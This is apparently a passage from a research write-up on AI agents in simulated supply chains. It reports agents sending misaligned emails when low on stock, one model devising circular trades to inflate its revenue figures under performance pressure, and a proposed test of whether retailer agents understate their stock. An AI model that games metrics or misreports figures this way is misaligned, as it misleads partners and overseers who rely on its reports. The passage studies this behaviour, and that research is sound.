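Agents that were low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, which would raise a 12.6% chance to about 19%. This fits the bargaining models, in which a firm with empty shelves has the most reason to hide its stock level. But the result is only an association, and the emails may not have been about stock. The agents were also competitors rather than a supplier and its customer, and they could see the stock in one another's machines.

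The other party's response also matters. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate its revenue or net income, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. The trades would have been real but the resulting figures misleading. A false stock report doesn't require another agent's cooperation, but it misleads only if the partner believes it.

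*MANGO Arena* already has much of what a direct test needs, because it records each company's true stock along with its messages. If its supplier served two retailers and, in a shortage, sent the goods to whichever reported less stock, each retailer would gain by understating its stock. Researchers could use the records to count how often retailers did so, then compare the results with a version in which the supplier automatically received the true figures and another in which it received no stock figures.
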